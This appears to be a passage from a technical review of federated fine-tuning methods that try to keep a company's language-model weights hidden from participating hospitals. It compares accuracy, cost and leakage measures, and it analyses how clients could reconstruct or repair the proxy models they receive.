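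The complete method has a modest effect. Fan and colleagues report that with eight clients, each holding a different dataset, Llama 2 7B averaged 0.698 with the complete method and 0.681 with plain federated averaging. They do not discuss the method's conflict with secure aggregation, which is designed to hide the hospitals' individual updates from the server. The merging rule requires the server to compare those updates, so a company that uses it must give up that protection for the hospitals' data.

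After the last round, the server overwrites the matching blocks of the company's model with the trained ones and leaves the others unchanged, which requires no further training. FedPT instead leaves the company's whole model unchanged and corrects its predictions at run time, using the difference between the predictions of the trained and untrained proxies. Fan and colleagues tried this with their own proxy and got a slightly higher overall score, 0.72 instead of 0.70, but the company then has to run two proxies alongside its model for every answer.

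### Accuracy and cost

The table gives average accuracy on Llama 2 7B over eight tests, four on question answering and four on language understanding, with half of the blocks removed. In the first column, four clients share one dataset at a time. In the second, eight clients each have a different dataset.

| | Four similar clients | Eight different clients |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.505 | 0.505 |
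| FedOT | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| FedBiOT | 0.554 | 0.516 |
| FedProxy | 0.699 | 0.698 |
| Central training on pooled data | 0.772 | 0.772 |

FedProxy achieves roughly 70% of the improvement that central training does, while FedSP and FedBiOT achieve less than 20%. The tests somewhat exaggerate this lead, since more than half of FedProxy's gain over the untuned model comes from two of them. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the untuned model scores 0.495, no better than chance, and FedProxy scores 0.966. On CommonsenseQA, the score rises from 0.31 to 0.73. Llama 2 7B can surely recognise a bad review already, so the training probably taught it, in part, how to answer in the expected form. Teaching a model new medical knowledge may be harder.

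Fan and colleagues attribute the lead to their proxy's design and not just to the larger number of trained weights. To support this, they let FedOT's clients train the emulator as well as the end layers, which raised FedOT's average only from 0.530 to 0.531. But they do not say whether the trained emulator blocks went back into the company's model. If only the end layers did, as in standard offsite-tuning, the server discarded most of the extra training, and the comparison is weak evidence that the design explains the lead.

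FedProxy costs the hospitals more than FedOT. Fan and colleagues count costs in parameters:

| | FedOT | FedProxy |
|---|---|---|
| First download | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Exchanged per round | 19 million | 76 million |
| Trained at the client | 9.5 million | 38 million |

At 16-bit precision, the first download is about 7 GB, and each round adds about 150 MB. This would be easy for hospitals to manage but too much for phones.

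The company could withhold more of its model, but its own results would suffer. In Fan and colleagues' tests with similar clients, removing 30% of the blocks gave an average of 0.747, removing 50% gave 0.699, and removing 70% gave 0.567, not far above the untuned 0.505. Their theoretical analysis offers an explanation by including an error term for the removed blocks, which keep their old values while the rest of the model adapts. The proof replaces √α, where α is the fraction of blocks removed, with the smaller number α without a valid reason, so the stated bound does not follow, but the experiments still support the general point that removing more blocks worsens results.

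### Which weights the clients end up with

Fan and colleagues describe pruning the company's model to make a small one, although they call this distillation. The server uses the public text only to compute Block Influence, and nothing in the method changes the weights of the blocks that remain. They call the proxy "a direct sub-network of the LLM". In the experiment, every client therefore downloaded about 3.5 billion of Llama 2's 7 billion parameters at their true values.

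The server also sends the merged proxy to every client at the start of each round, so in the last round clients receive trained blocks that are only one round of changes away from their final form. The other half of the finished model consists of original blocks that the training never changed, and these are all a client lacks. If the company's original model ever leaked, any former client could combine the two halves and have nearly the finished model.

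At the same level of compression, plain layer-drop without distillation discloses as many exact weights as FedProxy, but from different blocks. Layer-drop removes blocks at even intervals, so the client's activations differ from the company's soon after the first end layers. If Block Influence removes mostly middle and later blocks, as Men and colleagues found, a FedProxy client has a long unbroken run of early blocks and can compute the company's exact activations for any text, up to the first removed block.

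Distillation changes this picture because it moves the weights:

| Proxy | Original blocks that clients receive exactly | Blocks with changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-drop without distillation | All that the server sends | None |
| Layer-drop with distillation | The end layers | The emulator |
| FedSP | None | One |
| FedBiOT | The end layers, perhaps the emulator too | Depends on how the server distills |
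| FedProxy | All that the server sends | None |

FedSP reveals the least by far. Its proxy for GPT-2 XL has one distilled block of about 31 million parameters, and most of the proxy's other 80 million parameters are probably the token embedding table.

It is less clear how much of the original model FedBiOT hides from clients. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for showing clients too many original layers, and say that their clients know only the end layers because the emulator's weights have changed. But in their pseudocode, the server copies the emulator's blocks from the original model, then trains only low-rank adapters for them and sends these to clients separately. A client that ignored the adapters would have the original blocks. The claim holds only if the server changes the blocks' own weights in the distillation before the first round, and the paper does not make clear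 whether it does.

Distillation may not hide the original weights well, because the emulator starts from them and may not move far during training. In the tuned versions of Mistral 7B that Horwitz and colleagues studied, weights typically differed from the originals by about 0.00003. An emulator that has to make up for missing blocks probably changes more, but none of these papers measures how much.

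FedProxy could not simply add a distillation step, because its last step relies on the exact copies. Distillation would train the blocks to compensate for the missing ones, and overwriting the originals with them would carry that compensation into the full model, where no blocks are missing. The server could instead add only the hospitals' changes to its own weights, as FedLPP does with adapters, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

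## Hiding weights by masking and quantization

A proxy built by removing blocks gives clients exact copies of the blocks it keeps, unless the server retrains them. FedQSN, the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps every block, but the server blanks out some columns of each matrix inside and rounds the other numbers coarsely.

### From the server's weights to the proxy and back

The method works as follows:

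1. Before training, the server sets a random share p₁ of the columns in every attention and feed-forward matrix to zero. This *server mask* is the same for all clients and never changes.
2. In each round, the server blanks out a further random share p₂ of the columns, chosen separately for each selected client. This is the *client mask*.
3. After each masking, the server divides the remaining columns by 1 − p.
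4. It rounds the result to ω bits per weight and sends it to the client.
5. The client trains this proxy on its own records and returns the change in each weight.
6. The server averages the changes and adds them to its own unrounded weights.
7. After the last round, the server puts the original columns back where the server mask had removed them.

In the product Wx, column j of W multiplies the j-th number of the input, so that number has no effect on the layer's output if the column is zero. Step 3 enlarges the other columns to keep the output the same size on average. Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units, uses the same correction.

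For step 4, the server rounds in blocks of 256 numbers, as in FedLPP. If M is the largest absolute value in a block, the printed formula replaces each weight x with the whole number

round( (2^(ω−1) − 1) · x / M )

and the client reverses the scaling to get usable weights. At three bits the factor is 3, so the possible values are −3 to 3.

In a small example, a matrix has two rows and four columns, which all fit in one block. Each mask removes one column because p₁ is 1/4 and p₂ is 1/3, values far higher than in the experiments. The server mask removes the second column, and this hospital's mask removes the fourth.

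| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30, −0.12, 0.09, 0.21 | −0.06, 0.45, 0.18, −0.24 |
| After the server mask | 0.40, 0, 0.12, 0.28 | −0.08, 0, 0.24, −0.32 |
| After the client mask | 0.60, 0, 0.18, 0 | −0.12, 0, 0.36, 0 |
| After rounding to three bits | 0.60, 0, 0.20, 0 | −0.20, 0, 0.40, 0 |

Suppose training at the hospital lowers the first number from 0.60 to 0.57, and the hospital returns the change, −0.03. If no other hospital takes part, the server lowers its own value from 0.40 to 0.37. At the end, the server restores −0.12 and 0.45 in the second column.

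Xu and colleagues call this last step a logical AND, but it just combines the trained columns with the hidden originals. They do not mention that the trained columns are still scaled up to compensate for the missing columns, which have now been restored. The server should scale them back down, which would turn 0.37 into about 0.28. Without this correction, the values in the trained columns would be 11% too large at p₁ = 0.1.

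The paper also describes step 6 in two ways. In the main text, the server adds the clients' changes to its own weights, but in the appendix's algorithm, it averages the weights that clients return. Averaging would overwrite the server's precise values with rounded ones in the first round, so the main text is more likely to be right.

FedQSN puts a heavy load on the hospitals because they train every weight of a full-sized model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes only 2 GB to download at two bits per weight, but the method does not quantize the changes the hospitals send back. At 16 bits per weight, each hospital would upload 16 GB per round.

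### How large the gap is

Xu and colleagues tested FedQSN on the same four datasets as FedLPP, which rounds only the adapters. On average, the company's global model scored 33.91 BLEU and the proxy sent to clients scored 25.15, or 74% of the global score. The gap between the two models was 8.76 points, compared with 2.14 in FedLPP's published averages, and the global model scored only 0.69 points lower than FedLPP's. However, FedLPP was trained for 100 rounds and FedQSN for 10.

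The next table shows how the number of bits affects BLEU scores on E2E, the restaurant dataset. The model is GPT-2 Medium, and both masks are set to 0.1.

| Bits | Global model | Proxy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.90 | 8.29 | 31.61 |
| 2 | 52.14 | 24.74 | 27.40 |
| 3 | 54.18 | 41.56 | 12.62 |
| 4 | 54.98 | 48.18 | 6.80 |
| Unprotected training | 56.40 | – | – |

Unlike in FedLPP, the gap grows steadily as the number of bits decreases. This makes sense because FedQSN also rounds the backbone, and the coarser settings destroy most of it. If the weights in a block of 256 follow a bell curve, the largest typically lies about three standard deviations from zero. The printed formula then rounds about 17% of the weights to zero at four bits, 38% at three and 87% at two.

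Xu and colleagues recommend three or four bits because the global model's performance drops too much at one or two. Two bits may be enough for a hospital consortium. When five clients all took part in every round, the global model scored 56.20 at two bits, only 0.68 points below unprotected training, and the proxy scored 40.02. When the server picked 5 of 25 clients each round, the global model scored 3.47 points below unprotected training.

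The gap persisted in larger models, again with two bits and both masks at 0.1:

| Model | Global model | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 55.70 | 38.26 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.19 | 40.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.25 | 39.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.45 | 38.59 |

The larger proxies are no better than the small ones, which is encouraging for the company, but these results are weak evidence of how much of Llama's general ability the proxy keeps. The global models hardly differ either. Llama 3.1 8B has more than twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium and beats it by only a quarter of a point, so turning a restaurant's details into a sentence is too easy a task to show what a large model can do.

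### Rounding provides most of the protection

The appendix separates the two techniques, again on E2E with GPT-2 Medium:

| | Global model | Proxy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both masks at 0.1, no rounding | 56.71 | 55.99 | 0.72 |
| Both masks at 0.2, no rounding | 55.39 | 53.72 | 1.67 |
| Four bits, no masks | 56.94 | 48.89 | 8.05 |
| Two bits, no masks | 54.41 | 32.78 | 21.63 |

With both masks set to 0.1, each matrix is missing about 19% of its columns, yet the proxy performs almost as well as the global model. Masks alone therefore do very little to keep the model's capability from clients, and their main use is to withhold parameters.

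A further set of experiments varied the masks:

| Server mask | Client mask | Global model | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 54.57 | 47.50 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 54.67 | 47.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 55.46 | 46.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 56.02 | 48.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 53.01 | 27.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 52.78 | 40.64 |

These numbers are too irregular to support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that masking substantially weakens the proxy while barely harming the global model. Raising the client mask from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the proxy by 2.5 points with the smaller server mask and by 13 with the larger one, even though the client receives less of the model.

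### Inconsistencies in the published numbers

The mask experiments used two-bit precision, according to their caption, so their third row should match the two-bit result in the bit-width experiments, which used the same masks. But the proxy scores 46.41 in the third row and 24.74 in the bit-width experiments. It scores 40.02 in the five-client run, which has the same stated settings.

The rest of the paper explains most of this. The comparison of client numbers links 24.74 to the run with 25 clients and 40.02 to the run with five. The appendix repeats the 46.41 result and the row with both masks at 0.2 and labels both as four bits, so the caption is probably wrong for at least those two rows. At four bits, 46.41 is close to the 48.18 in the bit-width experiments.

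The results also seem to contain copying errors. The proxy with masks of 0.1 and 0.2 and the four-bit proxy without masks have identical scores on all five metrics, so at least one entry is probably wrong. For the five-client run at two bits, the appendix lists the scores of unprotected training as those of FedQSN's global model, which makes the gap look 0.68 points wider than it is.

For the one-bit result, ω = 1, so the factor 2^(ω−1) − 1 is zero and the formula turns every weight into zero. A proxy made that way would contain nothing of the company's attention and feed-forward matrices, and training on it is very unlikely to have brought the global model to 39.90. The experiments may instead have used the rounding scheme the paper cites from Zhu and colleagues, which has three levels at its "one bit" setting, but the paper does not say so.

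These errors do not change the main finding, since the proxy scores below the global model in every published row. But they make it hard to choose settings from the tables, because a company cannot be sure which precision produced which gap in score.

### What repeated or pooled downloads reveal

Each of these scores comes from a single proxy. Xu and colleagues did not test an attack that combines saved or shared downloads, so what follows is an analysis of the published method, not an experimental result.

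A column stays unseen if the server mask hides it, which happens with probability p₁. Otherwise, it stays unseen only if the client mask hides it in every download. With m independent downloads, the expected share of columns that nobody in the group has seen is

p₁ + (1 − p₁) · p₂^m

With both masks at 0.1, the share of unseen columns is 19% after one download, 10.9% after two and about 10.1% after three. The share never falls below 10%, because the server mask hides the same columns every time. Without a server mask, a matrix with 1,024 columns would have about 102 unseen columns after one download and, on average, 0.1 after four.

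The formula gives the same result whether three hospitals pool their files from one round or one hospital takes part in three rounds. In the five-client experiment, every client took part in all ten rounds, so each could reach the 10% floor alone. When the server picks 5 of 25 clients each round, each client takes part in two of the ten rounds on average, so collusion helps more.

The mask experiments could not show this difference between the two masks. A server mask alone and a client mask alone gave nearly the same proxy scores, 47.50 and 47.72, because either one removes a tenth of the columns from a single download. After several downloads, one mask still hides a tenth of the columns, while the other hides almost none.

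Pooling probably adds little capability. It lets the hospitals fill in the columns that the client masks removed, which gives them something like the proxy with only a server mask. That proxy scored 47.50, and the one with both masks scored 46.41. The server mask keeps some original weights secret, but the test without rounding suggests that a thief would not need them.

### Why the rounding errors do not average out

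FedQSN's rounding is deterministic, so hospitals can't recover the precise weights by averaging many rounded copies of the same weights. As long as the largest entry in a block also stays the same, a given weight gets the same error every time, whereas random errors would tend to cancel. For example, if 0.18 is rounded to 0.20, the average of a hundred copies is still 0.20.

Deterministic rounding is safer than random rounding for a company that sends the same weight many times, because a client could estimate the weight by averaging randomly rounded copies. Suppose the company rounds 0.2 to a whole number. Plain rounding always gives 0, but adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 before rounding gives 1 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average approaches 0.2. *Communication Efficient Private Federated Learning Using Dithering* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2023) uses a form of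 random rounding in which the sender adds a random number before rounding and the receiver subtracts it afterwards. The paper shows that this can reproduce the effect of the noise that a trusted aggregator would otherwise add to protect clients' data.

FedQSN's errors can still vary between downloads, however, because the client masks can change the scale. Suppose the two largest entries in a block are 0.60 and 0.50, and another weight is 0.28. At two bits, the formula allows only −M, 0 and M, where M is the largest entry left after masking, so any weight below half of M becomes 0. With M = 0.60, a client receives 0 for the weight of 0.28. If another client's mask removes the column with the largest entry, M falls to 0.50 and that client receives 0.50 for the same weight. Together, the two clients can tell that the weight lies between 0.25 and 0.30. They also learn the two largest entries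 exactly, after correcting for a constant factor that they can work out from the size of the masks. This leak is slow because a client mask of 0.1 removes the largest entry in about one download in ten.

Training also changes the weights themselves. If a weight slowly rises from 0.28 to 0.31 while M stays at 0.60, the client receives 0 until the weight passes 0.30 and then receives 0.60. The client can tell from the jump that the weight is then about 0.30, and could estimate its earlier value from how the client's own training moved it. The weight's movement acts like the random numbers in dithering, but fine-tuning usually moves weights by much less than one step of a two-bit scale, so most weights would never cross a boundary. At four bits, the steps are a seventh as large, so more weights would cross. The changes also make older downloads less accurate, which slightly helps the company.

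A client that breaks the protocol could cause such jumps deliberately. It would return a change that raises chosen weights by a known amount, then check in the next round which of them had crossed a boundary. By adjusting the amount each round, it could roughly halve its uncertainty about many weights at once. The other clients' updates would blur the result, and large shifts would damage the global model enough for others to notice. But secure aggregation, which Xu and colleagues include in FedQSN, would stop the server from tracing the damage to one client. This attack is hypothetical, and ten rounds would give the client few attempts.

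### Quantization against an eavesdropper

Most research on quantization in federated learning has aims other than hiding weights from clients. Many methods in the survey *Quantization in Federated Learning* (2026) reduce how much data devices have to send. *Securing Model Weights Against Eavesdropping Adversaries in Federated Learning Using Quantization* (Chakrabarti and Maity, 2026) uses quantization to keep the model secret from an outsider who intercepts messages, rather than from the clients.

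An earlier paper, *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025), studied an eavesdropper who intercepts a client's uploads and uses them to estimate the model. It measured protection by the squared error of that estimate. Protection is zero if the client uploads its whole model, because the eavesdropper can copy it, but some protection remains if the client uploads only changes. For example, an eavesdropper who sees that a weight fell by 0.10 and then by 0.05 knows that it fell by 0.15 in total, but not whether it started at 2 or at −1.

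This protection weakens if the eavesdropper starts with a good guess of the weights, which Chakrabarti and Maity call a warm initialization. Their defence rounds clients' uploads to a few bits and uses adaptive clipping. Clipping replaces any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. With a range of −0.1 to 0.1, a change of 0.25 becomes 0.1. A narrow range allows finer steps for small values but distorts large ones, and an adaptive rule adjusts the range during training.

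Chakrabarti and Maity prove that the protection stays above zero throughout training, whether clients upload whole models or only changes. FedQSN offers only experimental evidence for its protection. However, a nonzero error rules out only perfect recovery, and the error could still be too small to affect how well the copy works.

The evidence that the copy is useless comes from image classification experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. With up to 1,000 clients holding different kinds of data, the defence reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing (10% and 1%, respectively). The global model stayed within 4% of the accuracy it reached without quantization. The method has yet to show similar results on a language model.

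A hospital has much more information than this eavesdropper because the server sends it a starting model in the first round and an updated one whenever it takes part. It does not have to reconstruct the model from fragments of other clients' messages. A defence against outsiders, like encryption in transit, must leave the weights readable for the hospital.

The defence can make the eavesdropper's copy worthless because the server builds the global model from the clients' updates, which don't depend on that copy. A hospital computes its updates from its copy, so ruining that copy also ruins the training. FedQSN's one-bit setting came closest to giving hospitals a worthless proxy, with a score of 8.29, but it also lowered the score of the company's own model by more than 16 points.

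## What proxy comparisons measure and what they miss

That score of 8.29 is for a proxy exactly as it left the server. Most of the published evidence for protection consists of two measurements on proxies in this state. The *performance gap* is the global model's score minus the proxy's score on the same task. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two models' weights align. Both are easy to compute, but a company needs to know what a client can do with the proxy after receiving it.

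### Comparing the best checkpoints

A federated run produces a new global model and new proxies in every round. The comparisons for FedLPP and FedQSN use the best global model and the best proxy from any round. Xu and colleagues call this a realistic worst case, because the server and the clients would each keep the best model they had seen. Zhu and colleagues also require the global model to score best on every metric.

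This rule sets no minimum margin, so even FedLPP's lead of 0.27 BLEU points at "one bit" counted as protection. Using these five metrics also helps less than using five independent ones would, because all five compare the model's wording with the same reference texts and usually rise and fall together.

The comparison does not measure the worst case either, because Xu and colleagues score only the proxy that the client receives. The protocol has the client train this proxy for one to five passes through its own records, and the client can save the trained copy before returning the changes. This copy requires no extra work and probably suits the task better than the downloaded proxy.

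### FedProxy before and after training

FedProxy's experiments show how much this omission can matter, because Fan and colleagues scored their proxy before and after training. They removed half of the blocks and scored the proxy on four question-answering and four language-understanding tests.

| | Question answering | Language understanding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 0.460 | 0.549 | 0.505 |
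| Its proxy, untrained | 0.224 | 0.521 | 0.373 |
| Its proxy, trained | 0.426 | 0.860 | 0.643 |
| Finished model | 0.594 | 0.804 | 0.699 |
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 0.602 | 0.729 | 0.665 |
| Its proxy, untrained | 0.251 | 0.442 | 0.346 |
| Its proxy, trained | 0.471 | 0.856 | 0.664 |
| Finished model | 0.669 | 0.845 | 0.757 |

Random guessing would score about 0.24 on question answering and 0.46 on language understanding, so the untrained proxies are close to useless. Fan and colleagues base their case for protection on this weakness. They do not discuss the trained proxy, although its scores are in the same table.

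Training on at most 5,000 examples per task changed the results. On language understanding, both trained proxies beat the company's finished model, so FedProxy would fail Zhu and colleagues' rule with either model. On question answering, both trained proxies still scored below even the untuned original models. The question-answering tests draw more on science and everyday knowledge, and a few thousand examples apparently could not restore what each model lost when half of its blocks were removed.

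The performance gap also depends on how the company uses the clients' work. When Fan and colleagues used the proxies to correct Llama 2's predictions at run time, the company's language-understanding score was 0.873 instead of 0.804. The company would then lead the proxy by 0.013 instead of trailing it by 0.057, even though the clients would hold the same file. The gap can therefore widen in the company's favor even when the clients gain just as much.

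Different threats call for different comparisons:

| What the company fears | What to compare |
|---|---|
| A client stops paying for general use | The client's best model and the company's untuned model, on general tests |
| A client keeps or resells the new skill | The client's best model and the finished model, on the new task |
| A client practises attacks on a copy | How often the copy and the original give the same answer, including the same wrong answer |
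| A competitor uses the weights as a head start | The cost of reaching a given score with the proxy and without it |

Fan and colleagues compare the untrained proxy with the untuned model, which covers the first of these threats only for a client that never trains the proxy further. The performance gap that FedLPP and FedQSN report concerns the new skill, and it too covers only a client that never trains the proxy further. Neither the performance gap nor cosine similarity measures how often the copy and the original agree, so a company worried about attacks rehearsed on the copy learns very little from either.

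### What cosine similarity captures

To compute the cosine similarity, one writes all the weights of each model as a long list. If wᵢ are the global model's weights and vᵢ the proxy's, then

cos = Σ wᵢvᵢ / ( √(Σ wᵢ²) · √(Σ vᵢ²) )

Xu and colleagues report 0.995 for FedLPP and 0.805 for FedQSN, and take the lower value as evidence of better protection.

Masking has a simple effect on this measure. Suppose that all columns have the same length, meaning the same sum of squares, and that the server sets a share p of them to zero. The top of the fraction falls to 1 − p of its full value, and the proxy's length falls to √(1 − p) of the original length. This gives

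cos = (1 − p) / √(1 − p) = √(1 − p)

With both of FedQSN's masks at 0.1, 19% of the columns are hidden and the cosine is √0.81, or 0.9. Scaling up the remaining columns does not change the cosine, because it does not depend on overall length.

Without rounding, a client in this position knows 81% of the weights exactly, apart from a constant factor. The server could also reach a cosine of 0.9 by adding independent random noise, about half as large as a typical weight, to every weight. The client would then know none of them exactly. The cosine is the same in both cases because it averages over all the weights. It also doesn't measure whether the client could work out the hidden weights from the visible ones.

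Cosine similarity can rank methods misleadingly. If a proxy lacks half of the original model's blocks, all of equal norm, and the missing blocks count as zeros, its cosine similarity to the original is √0.5, or about 0.71. By this measure, FedProxy would look safer than FedQSN, even though FedProxy's clients download half of the original weights at their true values.

A low cosine also does not mean that a model works badly. In Xu and colleagues' tests, four-bit rounding alone weakened the proxy far more than masks alone did, even though rounding keeps the weights more similar to the originals. The cosine is about 0.99 for four-bit rounding of weights that follow a bell curve, and about 0.9 for the masks. In an extreme case, a company could shuffle the units inside every feed-forward module. The cosine for those matrices would drop to nearly zero, but the model's answers would not change.

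The paper gives too little detail to determine what the published 0.805 consists of. Its appendix gives the model, GPT-2 Medium, and the precision, two bits, but not the sizes of the masks. Estimates from the method's description, assuming bell-curve weights, put two-bit rounding alone at about 0.71 under FedQSN's printed formula and about 0.81 with the four values that FedLPP uses. Two masks of 0.1 would lower these estimates to about 0.64 and 0.73. The published figure is higher than both, so the measurement may have used lighter masks or none, or it may have included parts of the model that the server leaves unaltered.

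FedLPP's cosine similarity of 0.995 is even less informative. Its clients are meant to have the public backbone, which is identical in both models and makes up nearly all of the weights being compared. If the adapters contributed half a percent of the squared length, the cosine would be 0.995 even when the clients' adapters had nothing in common with the server's. A useful measurement for FedLPP would cover only the adapters, since they are the only secret part.

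For a secret backbone, it would be more useful to report what share of the weights a client knows exactly and how accurately it can predict the rest. The prediction accuracy needs a baseline, because anyone can already guess the weights quite well if the company built its model from a public one.

### How far a client can repair the proxy

A low score for the proxy as sent gives only a lower bound on capability leakage, since the client can train it further. Researchers do the same kind of repair when they shrink models for ordinary use, removing parts of a model (*pruning*) and then training the rest. Their results give a good idea of how much training the repair takes, but they don't transfer directly to a client such as a hospital, because the researchers choose which parts to remove and may still have the original model to help them.

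In an early example, *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut Llama 2 7B down to 2.7 billion parameters and trained the smaller model on 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They used a public collection of text, because Llama 2's training data is secret, and did not use the original model as a teacher. The smaller model averaged 56.7 on 11 tests, compared with 64.6 for Llama 2 7B. It slightly beat OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, an open model that scored 55.7 after training on a trillion tokens. Xia and colleagues estimated that their method took 3% of the compute needed to train such a model from scratch.

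The repair was uneven. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the original model scored 46.6 and the repaired model scored 26.4, barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

A more recent study measures what the inherited weights contribute. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, removed half of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the remaining model on public text. They also trained a model of the same shape from random weights on the same text. The table gives average percent accuracy on eight tests. The complete Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.0.

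| Tokens of training | Pruned Llama | Random start | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | – | – |
| 10 billion | 61.9 | 49.8 | 12.1 |
| 30 billion | 64.1 | 55.5 | 8.6 |
| 250 billion | 68.0 | 66.0 | 2.0 |
| 500 billion | 69.2 | 67.3 | 1.9 |

Training on ten billion tokens recovered more than two thirds of what pruning had destroyed. By the common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, that training would take one data-centre GPU about 600 hours at a realistic speed, or eight GPUs roughly three days. A large hospital or a small competitor could manage that. Training on 500 billion tokens would take the same eight GPUs about five months.

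The last column estimates how much the original weights are worth to an attacker who has public text and computers but no other model. They are worth most to an attacker with a small budget. With enough training, a model that starts from random weights does nearly as well, but an attacker who can pay for that training has less reason to steal the weights.

A model's score right after pruning can also be a poor guide to its performance after repair. Xu, Lu and colleagues pruned another model, which they had pretrained themselves, in two ways. Removing whole blocks gave a perplexity of 364 on Wikipedia text, and making every block thinner gave 36,761. By these scores, the thinner model would be by far the safer proxy to send. After 50 billion tokens of repair, however, it had the lower perplexity, 9.01 compared with 9.41, and the higher average accuracy, 66.3% compared with 64.4%. The same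 reversal could happen with methods such as GradOT, which also thins the blocks and aims for a proxy that performs badly when the company sends it.

Withholding more of the model helps protect it. When Xu, Lu and colleagues kept only 2 of the 32 blocks, the inherited weights gave no advantage over a random start after training on 50 billion tokens. Thinning every block to remove the same share of parameters still left an advantage of 5.1 points. So the form of the proxy matters as well as its size, and a company that sends only a few whole blocks gives a thief a much less useful starting point. But FedProxy's training results collapsed when Fan and colleagues removed 70% of the blocks.

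### Skills that are hard to restore

In most of these tests, the model chooses among given answers. Repair works less well when the model has to write out a solution. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the blocks from several models, in some cases choosing the blocks by Block Influence, the score that FedProxy uses. They limited most of the repair to a single GPU with 80 GB of memory and tens of thousands of training examples.

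They trained the pruned models either on ready-made answers from public datasets or on answers that the complete model had written to the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B with Block Influence, the repaired model kept the following shares of the original's performance:

| | Choosing an answer | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ready-made answers | 88% | 32% |
| Trained on the complete model's answers | 90% | 63% |

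The written tasks were school mathematics, programming and summarisation. A hospital that never has the complete model may still be able to buy the model's answers, because the company sells access. A leakage test that ignores this could badly underestimate what a client can recover.

More training did not reliably close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues used about ten times as much data and compute with the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. The pruned model's share of the original's mathematics score rose from 33% to 54%, but its share on one of the programming tests fell from 40% to 26%. Its average share across the written tasks rose from 47% to 48%.

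Pruning also damaged simpler skills. Qwen's accuracy on problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 fell from 96% to 37%, and repair raised it only to 74%. Even when the team trained all the weights of a pruned Llama on math problems solved by the original, the pruned model reached at most 51.5% on new problems, compared with 79.3% for the original.

Minitron is a useful check on whether a much larger training budget would solve the problem. Its developers removed half of the blocks of Llama 3.1 8B and distilled the rest on about 94 billion tokens, with the complete model as teacher. Shrestha and colleagues then fine-tuned the published model, which solved 23.9% of the school mathematics problems, about half the original's score. They treat this result as only suggestive, because Minitron differs from their own experiments in how much of the model is missing, how its developers chose the layers to remove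 and how they trained the rest. Minitron's developers also report stronger results after further training on mathematics, code and instructions.

Lighter pruning is much easier to undo. *LaCo*'s repair of Llama 2 took about a billion tokens, and newer methods get very close to the original model on some tests. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) reports 59.76% accuracy for LLaMA-7B with 20% of its structure removed, compared with 59.99% for the complete model. For models that process images and text, *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that using 5% of the training data worked nearly as well as using all of it at compression of 45% or less. The difference between using 5% and all of the data was larger at 60% compression.

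The hardware can be modest, too. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) takes models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, adds a trainable module after the point where blocks are missing, and measures the resources needed to train it on two RTX 3090 graphics cards. Xu and colleagues used four of the same cards for their federated experiments, so anyone able to join that kind of federation can probably attempt this kind of repair.

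None of these studies started from a federated proxy. A FedProxy client holds trained blocks that already contain the new skill, which should make repair for the new task easier. A FedQSN client has every block, but only at low precision, and we can infer little from these pruning results about how easily training can repair that loss of precision.

### Whether the gap is enough commercially

A company might reply that it does not need perfect secrecy. Zhu and colleagues argue that if no client ever receives the best model, the server keeps an advantage over every client, which protects the owner's fundamental interests. This argument has some merit, because a hospital that needs the best medical model may well keep paying for it, particularly if the alternative is weeks of repairing a proxy that still cannot do arithmetic. The company can also sell support and newer versions, and its contract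 may forbid clients to use the proxy for other purposes.

The argument holds only for customers who value the difference in quality, and a degraded model is good enough for many easy tasks. On the language-understanding tests in FedProxy's experiments, the client's proxy outperforms the model the company would be selling. The argument also assumes that the server's model will remain better than the proxy whatever the client does after receiving it, which the published comparisons don't test.

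The company has a stronger argument if the proxy is no better than a model clients can download for free. Fan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Suppose Llama 2 is the company's secret and Mistral is the best open-weight model. The trained Llama proxy averages 0.643 on the eight tests, while Mistral averages 0.665 without any training on the tasks. The proxy does much better than Mistral on language understanding (0.860 against 0.729) but much worse on question answering (0.426 against 0.602).

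A client could also fine-tune Mistral, which reached 0.801 when fine-tuned centrally on the pooled data. A single hospital with only its own records would presumably score lower, but Fan and colleagues did not test how much lower. Still, a thief in this hypothetical market would have little reason to want the Llama proxy, except perhaps for a skill that depends on other hospitals' data. Sheared LLaMA's one-point lead over OpenLLaMA suggests that a thief would also have little reason to want weights taken from a model of moderate quality.

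The conclusion would be different for a company whose model is far ahead of every open one. Half of that model, even heavily damaged, might be better than anything available for free, so the leak could be serious despite a large performance gap between the proxy and the original. A small gap may be harmless if open models are as good as both. So to judge its risk, a company needs to know both the gap and what the best open-weight model can do with the same data.

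### A stronger test

A more convincing test would give an attacker realistic resources and measure how much the proxy adds to them. For the hospital example, it could work as follows:

1. The researchers fix a budget. They might allow the attacker its own records, any public text, a stated number of paid queries to the company's model and eight data-centre GPUs for a week. By the estimate above, that is enough to train a half-size Llama 3.1 8B on about 22 billion tokens.
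2. They give the attacker every file that the server sent in every round, first to one hospital, then to groups of hospitals that pool their files and records.
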